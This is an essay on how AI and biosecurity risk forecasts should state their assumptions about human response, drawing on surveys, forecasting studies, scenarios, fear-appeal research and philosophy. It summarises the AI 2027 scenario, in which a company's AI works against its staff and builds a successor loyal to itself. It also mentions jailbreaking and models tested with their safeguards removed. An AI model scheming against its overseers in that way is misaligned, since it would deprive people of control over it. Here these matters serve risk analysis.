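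One way to judge how much of the gap this explains is to look at people who have estimated the risk under two levels of response. Ord's total risk falls from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. Shah's estimate for AI falls from about 10% without the extra effort to about 5% overall, though Aird thinks Shah later changed these to 15% and 9%. The second forum participant's estimate falls from 50% to 22%, or to 15% when counting only AI systems that people had built themselves. In each case, the expected response divides the risk by about two or three.

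The estimates differ by far more than a factor of three. The nine in Aird's unconditional sheet range from 0.05% to 50%, a factor of a thousand. In the 2023 survey, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, given that advanced AI exists, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Tripling a 4% estimate gives only 12%, so a factor of three can't explain the gap between these two groups.

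This argument has a gap. Four or five pairs of numbers from three people are not much to go on, and all three compare weak efforts with the efforts they expect. Someone who assumes an excellent response and someone who assumes none would be much further apart. Ord thinks that humanity could remove nearly all the risk if it tried hard enough. For Yudkowsky and Soares, an effective ban makes the difference between near-certain death and survival. Even so, few people who give a low figure seem to reach it by assuming a worldwide ban. The 0.05% came from James Fodor, who was answering Ord and disagreed with him about the danger itself. (Fodor also considered only one route to catastrophe, so part of that gap comes from the definition of the outcome.)

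The two forum participants who gave figures of over 95% and 50% if governance fails found, when they compared notes, that they had meant different conditions. Much of the gap between them therefore doesn't support the more direct objection, that people still disagree when the condition is the same. The first meant that whatever measures people tried were insufficient, given how hard the problem turned out to be. That condition is nearly circular, and it makes a figure close to 100% almost inevitable. The second meant that nobody made any policy effort, while companies still acted in their own commercial interest. If the lack of effort lasted indefinitely, the second participant's figure rose to 80–90%, which narrowed the gap from 45 points to perhaps ten, though this participant doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea.

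The second participant nevertheless thought a real disagreement remained. They had very little idea how hard it would be to keep AI systems under control, and had little sympathy for anyone who was confident either way. The first participant was confident that aligning a superintelligence would be much harder than building one, and rewording the condition will not settle this disagreement.

The Harvard survey is better evidence for the objection, since all 89 respondents were told to assume the same thing about outside intervention. Before the talk, 57% put the risk at 40% or more and 43% put it lower. However, the wording was loose and few of the respondents were experts.

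Differences in familiarity with AI safety may also explain some of the spread in estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the field's basic ideas. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risk also seemed to give higher figures. This could be because some people give low estimates without having met the arguments, but it could just as easily be because people who are already worried read more about them.

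Leaving out the response doesn't make answers scatter by itself, either. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The question was just as silent about the response as it had been in 2023. (The models presumably learned from many of the same published estimates, so their agreement says little about the real risk.)

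On this evidence, unstated assumptions about the response probably explain a modest part of the disagreement, and views about how hard AI will be to control explain more. AI Impacts could measure the effect of these assumptions with little extra work, because it already gives different respondents different versions of a question. It could tell one group to assume that governments pass no further laws on AI and companies keep safety spending where it is, and tell another to allow for whatever response they expect. With about 660 answers from each group and the same spread as in 2023, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 percentage points between the averages. If assuming business as usual doubled the average researcher's estimate, as it doubles Ord's, the difference would be about 16 points.

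## AI forecasts that compare several responses

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a somewhat similar survey about a much narrower danger than extinction. It asked one group of people about a human-caused epidemic, and varied both what AI could do and what people did about it.

### An epidemic with and without safeguards

In the study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then gave the risk in thirteen scenarios about what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would be able to do. Some questions also added safeguards. The experts' medians included these:

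| What the experts assumed | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The forecasts in the last two rows assume the same AI but different responses, a comparison that most estimates of AI risk lack. If the safeguards cause the whole difference, they lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since the forecasts only count epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. A government could weigh those deaths against the cost of the safeguards, which it couldn't do with Amodei's 25% estimate.

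The safeguards have three parts. Developers must keep the weights of leading models private (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it). They must also protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Finally, major economies must require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The institute leaves private weights out of its list of key findings, so someone who reads only that list will think the experts assumed weaker safeguards for the 0.4% forecast than they did.

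The 1.25% is less clear because its condition describes only what AI can do, so some experts may have allowed for a chance that governments and companies would adopt the safeguards anyway. If they thought this was 30% likely, the risk without safeguards would be about 1.6%, because 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.6% is roughly 1.25%. The safeguards would then reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points rather than 0.85. A separate forecast that assumes nobody adopts the safeguards would remove this ambiguity.

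### A condition met years early

According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then checked, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The risk figures fit the respondents' slow timetable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, the condition is that models achieve the result in the first quarter of 2026. If the risk is 1.5% in that case, an overall risk of 0.3% leaves room for at most a 20% chance of it happening, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. (Medians taken from many people needn't fit together exactly.)

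The 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 that already included some chance of better AI, and the experts said they would raise it fivefold on learning a test result. Perrigo (2025), in TIME's *In the Loop* column, reported that recent developments could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago", which treats the 0.3% as an estimate of the previous year's risk. The test result is also a sign of danger rather than a cause of it, since a company could raise a model's score by training it on the answers without helping anybody start an epidemic.

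The experts gave a higher risk for the test than for the influenza condition. This is odd, because an AI that lets half of non-experts make a virus is surely more alarming than one that does well on a test. The experts may have reasoned that if a model passed the test in early 2026, much better ones would exist by 2028, or the difference may be noise.

A separate report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, forecasts an increase of similar size. It puts the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist at 0.1%. The estimate rises to perhaps 0.6% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make something as complex as influenza and a further study of attack planning also finds a significant effect. Both conditions concern what AI can do, so a government could use the forecast to judge how worried to be, but not to work out which response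 would help.

### Which safeguards exist

By December 2026 the world had met the assumed safeguards only in part:

| Condition in the study | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models match top virologists on the test | Met since April 2025 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Not shown |
| Leading models must have private weights | Not met |
| Protection against jailbreaking | Some models have safeguards |
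| Major economies require screening of DNA customers and orders | Partly met in the United States |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out in July that anyone can adapt an open model privately, outside any regulatory regime. Experimenters have had to remove biological safeguards from models for research, which shows that some companies use them. It doesn't show how well those safeguards resist jailbreaking, and the study's condition doesn't define how well they must.

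Screening has moved furthest. On 5 November the United States issued a policy under which federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who have to check customers and orders. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) says the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by mid-October 2027, just before the year the experts were forecasting. It covers only federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules to everyone else. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would do so, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* mentions a similar bill in California.

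*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) still treats screening by more than 80% of suppliers as a goal for 2030.

The world therefore meets the condition for the 1.5% forecast, which doesn't mention safeguards, but it also has a partial response that the study's headline figures don't cover. It doesn't meet the condition for the 0.4% forecast, and no one has shown that it meets the condition for the 1.25% forecast, which requires a far more helpful AI than a good test score implies. If these forecasts were Metaculus questions, a moderator in 2028 might well have to annul the 0.4% question, and the most useful comparison would go unscored.

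### What a laboratory trial changed

Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is something that researchers can test directly. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters expected and what happened:

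| Completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The results match five successes among 76 people without models and four among 77 people with them, a difference of one person. If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 people with models would have succeeded. Four successes are strong evidence against that forecast but don't rule out a modest benefit, because four would not be very surprising if the true rate were 10%. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%, though the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

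AI models matched virologists on the written test sooner than forecasters expected, but gave beginners less practical help than predicted. A model can therefore match virologists on an exam without being able to turn a beginner into one.

Before the forecasters learned the results, they also estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the first study, even though a model had since met the virology condition. Taken at face value, the earlier conditional answers implied a risk nearer 1.5%. The two studies surveyed different people, so the gap doesn't show that individual experts failed to change their estimates as they had predicted. Still, the gap suggests that people overstate how much a result will alarm them, or that a result stops seeming alarming once it has arrived and nothing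 terrible has followed.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Because they saw both kinds of information at once, the fall can't be attributed to the trial results alone.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, had various results. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and only 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded. The last figure is close to the 1.25% that the first study's experts gave when half of non-experts could make influenza, which slightly supports both estimates. The forecasters predicted that only 7% of novices would succeed with models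 in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Trials like this matter because real epidemics will rarely test the forecasts. A 2028 without an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01 to 1. It would take about 76 such years to favour the lower figure by 2.5 to 1, as a single outcome with no epidemic and no response did in the virus example.

### Two endings for one story

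*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, compares two responses by giving one story two endings. A fictional American company has an AI system that does most of its research, and in the autumn of 2027 staff find evidence that the system is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they keep using it because China is close behind. The system designs its successor to be loyal to it, and a few years later AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts the system, returns to more transparent models and brings in outside researchers, who build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a small group of people holds a worrying amount of power.

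The two endings share everything up to the committee's decision, so they work like a pair of conditional forecasts without probabilities. But survival in the second ending takes more than a slowdown, because the researchers also have to solve, in months, a problem that many experts think could take far longer. Neither ending covers the cases in which people slow down and fail anyway, or race and are lucky. Without some idea of how likely those cases are, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between extinction and survival comes from the committee's choice.

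The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as a proposal for an international effort to control the pace of AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. The scenario starts from a response the group wants, whereas the group meant *AI 2027* as a prediction.

Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that AI is already speeding up AI research more than it did at the same point in *AI 2027*. He suggests a median date for superintelligence of early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", so the forecast explicitly assumes that nobody intervenes to slow AI development. Seventeen days later, Anthropic announced a slowdown of sorts.

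### Six weeks that delay AI by two or three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated the delay's effect using a computer model of how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later than they otherwise would, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

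The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the six weeks, with only the large training run on hold. Staff and existing models keep looking for better methods, which presumably makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The two men are measuring different things. A company that starts six weeks late can lose much of its lead over a rival, even if the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes.

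Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model for superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones:

| Wait | AI research fully automated | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
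|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a 42-day delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures assume that the waits apply throughout the period in which AI takes over its own research, and Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

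Each figure is the difference between two dates, one with the measure and one without. Because the modellers impose the measure themselves, the difference is a causal effect, which a survey answer may not be. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model, and nobody can check it by observing what would have happened if Anthropic had started training in November.

These forecasts do not estimate the risk of catastrophe. Converting a delay of two or three days into a change in risk would require knowing how much each day of delay reduces the risk and what Anthropic did with its six weeks. The company said it wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The six weeks could matter a great deal if better security stopped a theft, even if no forecast date changed, but if they achieve nothing, a three-day delay is unlikely to save any lives. Lifland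 thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, in which case all the measures in the table are far too short.

### A test with the defenders away

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test result and listed the defences missing from the test. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

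The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) mentions that the safeguards were off, but the headline omits this, and its five hours is the time of the fastest run.

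This is a measurement, not a forecast, and it isn't quite a no-action baseline because the network's passive defences were in place. Twelve successes in twelve attempts establish that the model nearly always succeeds under those conditions, but they don't show how much the safeguards or a security team would help. To measure that, AISI would have to repeat the test on the same network with the safeguards, with a security team, and with both. It could do so in weeks, for a few thousand pounds in computing if each run cost $50, as the quickest did.

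### What the extra figures are worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that it is wrong to think of building AI as rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because people's choices change the risk. A forecast that gives only one number encourages people to think this way. The epidemic study is more useful because readers can ask which safeguard the experts were too hopeful about if they distrust the 0.4%, or why nobody has made the safeguards compulsory if they accept it.

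The numbers are less trustworthy than the format. In the follow-up, the middle half of the 77 forecasters gave initial risk estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the median of 0.3% hides wide disagreement. Some respondents may also have assumed that governments with the safeguards would be more competent, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

When the same people are asked about each condition, someone who has just put the risk at 1.25% can see that adding two sensible precautions is supposed to lower it. Splitting the respondents, as AI Impacts does, would avoid this problem, but 46 experts make only two groups of 23. If the experts disagreed as widely as the forecasters in the follow-up, comparing groups that small could not reliably detect a difference between 1.25% and 0.4%.

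## Whether conditional warnings persuade

The epidemic study gave governments one figure that assumed safeguards and one that didn't. A government can understand both and still do nothing, so some people accept that conditional warnings are accurate but think they are too weak to make anyone act.

Schubert made this argument in the essay on sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how hard people will try to avert a disaster. It has five steps:

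1. People usually do a lot of work to prevent a disaster that they can see coming.
2. Listeners know this.
3. So a warning about what will happen "if no action is taken" describes a situation that they don't expect, and gives them little reason to do anything new.
4. If they hear instead that disaster is likely all things considered, they learn that the efforts they were counting on will probably fall short.
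5. They try harder, and the prediction turns out wrong.

Schubert offered this as a possible reason why people predict disasters when they could have warned of them, without recommending the practice.

The third step is a fair criticism of warnings that use a strict no-action baseline. A minister who hears "60% if nobody responds" can reasonably think that somebody will. But this also weakens the fourth step, because if people will probably respond, the overall risk is lower. In the virus example it is 25%, so an honest forecaster who drops the condition has to announce less than half the original figure. The flat prediction is more alarming only if the forecaster exaggerates, or puts "disaster" in the headline and the 25% in the small print.

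A weaker version of the argument still holds. A minister might worry more about "25%, even after everything governments will probably do" than about "60% if they do nothing", because she can't assume that somebody else will deal with the remaining risk. Ord's 1 in 6 also takes the expected response into account. But she can't learn from such a figure whether further effort would help.

### Prophets of doom

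Philosophers had defended alarming prophecies long before Schubert's essay. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas proposed a rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, Jonas reasoned that technology's effects reach further than anyone can predict, and that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. People readily fear for their own lives but hardly for distant descendants, whose fate they won't share, so Jonas thought they had a duty to imagine the calamity and let it frighten them.

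This is mainly a rule about which forecast to act on. A minister can follow it by preparing for the worst case while telling everyone that her best estimate of its probability is 25%. The rule is less helpful when the response could also be disastrous. Warnings like Ehrlich's were followed by coercive population policies that were disastrous for the people subjected to them.

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. He dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died, that they themselves are the dead, and that the flood happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Dupuy argues that people can know about a catastrophe without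 believing in it, and that because more evidence won't change this, the prophet has to make the future feel as real as the past.

Dupuy doubts that an ordinary preventive warning can persuade people, since it only describes what would have happened if nobody had taken precautions. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, gives the example of Bison futé, the French traffic service, which announces the jams that will form if drivers keep to their plans. The announcement involves no paradox, but it is not a prophecy either. His "enlightened doomsaying" instead treats the future as fixed, with the catastrophe already in it.

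If people believe a prophet of catastrophe and act, the catastrophe doesn't come, so it wasn't in the future after all. Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, compares this problem with French economic planning, in which planners looked for a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to bring it about. A catastrophe can't serve as the picture in the same way, because people who fear it enough will prevent it. Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". This leaves a small probability ε of catastrophe in the future, which keeps people afraid, and their fear prevents the catastrophe with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, people would have nothing to fear and the deterrent would fail.

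Dupuy is looking for a fixed point, a forecast that stays true after people hear it, with a very low probability. In the earlier example, where the chance of a response equalled the published risk, publishing 1% would have left the true risk at 59.5%. The scheme works only if people react to how terrible a catastrophe would be and hardly at all to how unlikely it is, which is a lot to ask. Dupuy's model is nuclear deterrence, where he suggests that dozens of near misses may have protected the world by keeping people from growing complacent. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded from the same near misses that "We lucked out".

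Dupuy, the best-known defender of doomsaying, rejects as absurd the view that experts should call disaster certain. He complains that the French "collapsologists", who study the coming collapse of industrial society, attribute this view to him. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain around 2030 and that people could alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such certainty discourages people from acting, just as blithe optimism does.

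### Nineveh

According to a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy named the doomsayer's problem after both Jonas and the biblical prophet Jonah. Jonah enters the Assyrian city of Nineveh and calls out, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" (ESV). The people turn from their evil ways, and God relents and spares the city. By the test in Deuteronomy 18:22, if a prophet's word doesn't come true, God did not speak it and nobody need fear the prophet. Jonah fails this test because his listeners repented, as a prophet would hope.

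Jeremiah 18:7–10 supplies the condition that Jonah left out. If God announces that he will destroy a nation and it turns from its evil, he will relent. If he announces that he will build up a nation and it does evil, he will withdraw the good he intended. The rule therefore makes promises conditional as well as threats. (By the standards of a testable warning, "turns from its evil" is about as vague as "adequate mitigation".)

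Commentators disagree about whether Jonah's prophecy to Nineveh was conditional. Bible Gateway's *Asbury Bible Commentary* stresses that it has no conditional clauses and no loopholes. Bible Study Tools' *Jonah 3 Footnotes* takes it to be conditional, because God would hardly have sent someone to preach to Nineveh unless he meant to warn it. Both can be right, since the first describes the prophecy's wording and the second its purpose. The Asbury commentary adds that the people saw the forty days as an opportunity to repent. If they had taken the prophecy literally, they would have had no reason to fast. They seem to have assumed that repentance might save them, which makes Nineveh a poor example of an unconditional prediction working where a conditional one would have failed.

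### Experiments with frightening messages

Conditional warnings can persuade people. Psychologists have shown this in many experiments on fear appeals, which are messages warning people that they will come to harm if they don't follow certain advice.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. The researchers measured the difference in attitudes, intentions and behaviour in standard deviations, written d. The average was 0.29. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the fear appeal ended up closer to its advice than the average person in the comparison group. (With no effect, it would be 50%.)

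Some of the messages also contained an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended action works or that the reader is able to do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated these two assurances in a later analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, which left out attitudes. The analyses overlap a good deal, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks:

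| Average effect (d) | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| With an assurance that the action works | 0.43 (either assurance) | 0.35 |
| Without it | 0.21 (neither assurance) | 0.18 |
| Messages about the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Warnings that assure people the action works have about twice the effect of warnings that don't. In the later analysis, assuring people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.29 with that assurance and 0.31 without it.

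Most of these comparisons are between different studies, and studies whose messages contained an assurance may have differed in other ways too. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which the experimenters themselves varied the assurance. It had a large effect in these comparisons, 0.79. But some of the messages without the assurance told people that the action was ineffective or difficult, so 0.79 may exaggerate the effect of merely leaving the assurance out.

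For the virus, "60% if governments don't respond" gives no assurance that a response would help, because the risk might be 60% either way. Adding "and 10% if they do" gives that assurance, so these findings favour giving both figures over giving the no-action figure alone. Dupuy himself mentions an English researcher's observation that communities tend to recognise a danger to the extent that they think solutions exist, which is awkward for him because he wants to present the danger as fated.

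Exaggerating a danger may not make a warning much more effective. Across 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between moderately and highly frightening messages (d = −0.05). The uncertainty around that estimate ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so highly frightening messages could still be somewhat better or worse. The researchers also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without an efficacy statement. This counts against the idea that people who hear only about the danger will give up or do the opposite of what the message recommends.

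These analyses test Schubert's argument only indirectly, because they compare stronger fear appeals with weaker ones or none. A direct test would compare "there will be a catastrophe" with "there will be a catastrophe unless we act". In Schubert's argument, listeners also relax because they expect other people to act. About 80% of the messages in the later analysis were about health, where listeners usually have to act themselves, as with flossing, and have little reason to expect others to do it for them.

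The 0.06 for environmental and social topics would fit his worry that conditional warnings are weak when many people share the work, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence for it. It comes from only 11 comparisons, and the earlier analysis found 0.24 for a similar group of messages.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues did find effects on behaviour, at least for messages that stressed both how serious the harm was and how likely the reader was to suffer it. But messages that change what individuals do may not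 persuade a parliament to pass a law.

### When a number sounds like fate

Schubert worries that people who hear a conditional forecast will relax. Others worry that people who hear an unconditional one will give up. In an online discussion about how to present estimates of existential risk, one participant imagined Alice telling Bob that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and Bob concluding that he will just have to accept it.

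Another participant replied that Alice can correct Bob by explaining that 5% is her unconditional forecast. She puts the risk at 1% if humanity takes the danger somewhat more seriously than she expects, and below 0.1% if humanity takes it as seriously as she thinks it should. Alice can add that she and Bob can help decide how seriously humanity takes it.

These figures avoid the weakness that Schubert found in "if no action is taken". Alice compares the effort she expects with a greater effort. Bob can't dismiss her condition by saying that people are bound to do something, because the effort she expects already includes that. The person who suggested the reply considered this comparison more important than a comparison with a smaller effort. That is right for someone deciding whether to join in, but someone deciding whether to cut an existing programme needs the second comparison.

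The same participant saw that a condition can mislead people too. "If humanity won't take this seriously, there's a 10% chance that we all die" could be true even if the chance were still 10% when humanity took it very seriously. The participant who had imagined Alice and Bob wondered how many people in Bob's place would instead persuade themselves that the 5% was nonsense. Neither participant had evidence about how common each reaction is. The fear-appeal experiments offer little evidence that people respond with resignation, as Bob did, but the messages in those experiments included advice, which a 5% estimate alone does not.

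### Saying what one does not expect

Suppose a forecaster thinks that if she says "There will be a catastrophe", governments will respond and the risk will then be 10%. If she says it, she asserts something she expects to be false. Dupuy accepts this description and writes that an effective prophet of doom has to be a false prophet, announcing a future he knows will not come about.

The case for publishing a false forecast can be strong. In the example where governments respond to one published number, the only accurate forecast leaves the risk at 40%, while a false forecast of 100% cuts it to 10%. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the lie saves 30,000 lives on average. Anyone who says that experts must never lie should be willing to apply that rule to this case.

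Jonas raised the possibility that saving humanity from ecological disaster would require a noble lie of the kind Plato described, and he called mass deception a "dangerous game". Dinneen reads this as another attempt to frighten readers, so that they change their habits willingly before anyone resorts to tyranny or lies. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, finds the proposal self-contradictory, because it would force people to take on a responsibility they ought to accept freely.

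Another, practical objection is that false prophecy works only while people don't know about it. Dupuy says that a prophet's method works better when the audience is unaware of it. Once ministers learn that experts say "will" when they mean "will, unless you act", they supply the condition themselves, and the flat prediction becomes no more persuasive than the conditional warning it replaced. It may become less persuasive, since ministers no longer know how far to discount it.

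The speaker also loses credibility when the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks the forecaster and a sceptic, who puts the risk at 1%, are equally likely to be right. Governments then respond, and nothing happens. If the forecaster had said "10% if governments respond", the listener's confidence in her should fall from 50% to 48%. If she had said 95% whatever anyone did, it should fall to 5%. Real audiences may ignore this difference and mock both forecasts. Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, because "To have been wrong may have been their merit". That is a good defence of someone whose alarm prevented the disaster, but people who were mistaken can use it too.

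Publishing both figures removes most of the conflict between honesty and persuasion. The forecaster can publicize "60% if you don't respond and 10% if you do" without asserting anything she doubts, and a government that compares the two figures has as much reason to act as a lie would have given it. The conflict remains for people who react only to a single number and for readers of newspapers that print only one, as many did with the 1.4 million Ebola cases. An honest speaker may persuade fewer of these people than a liar would, at least the first time.

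The forecaster may worry that governments will relax if she tells them she thinks a response is 70% likely. She can leave that figure out of her advice without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't imply that the 60% is her overall forecast. If somebody asks what probability she would bet on, she should say 25%.
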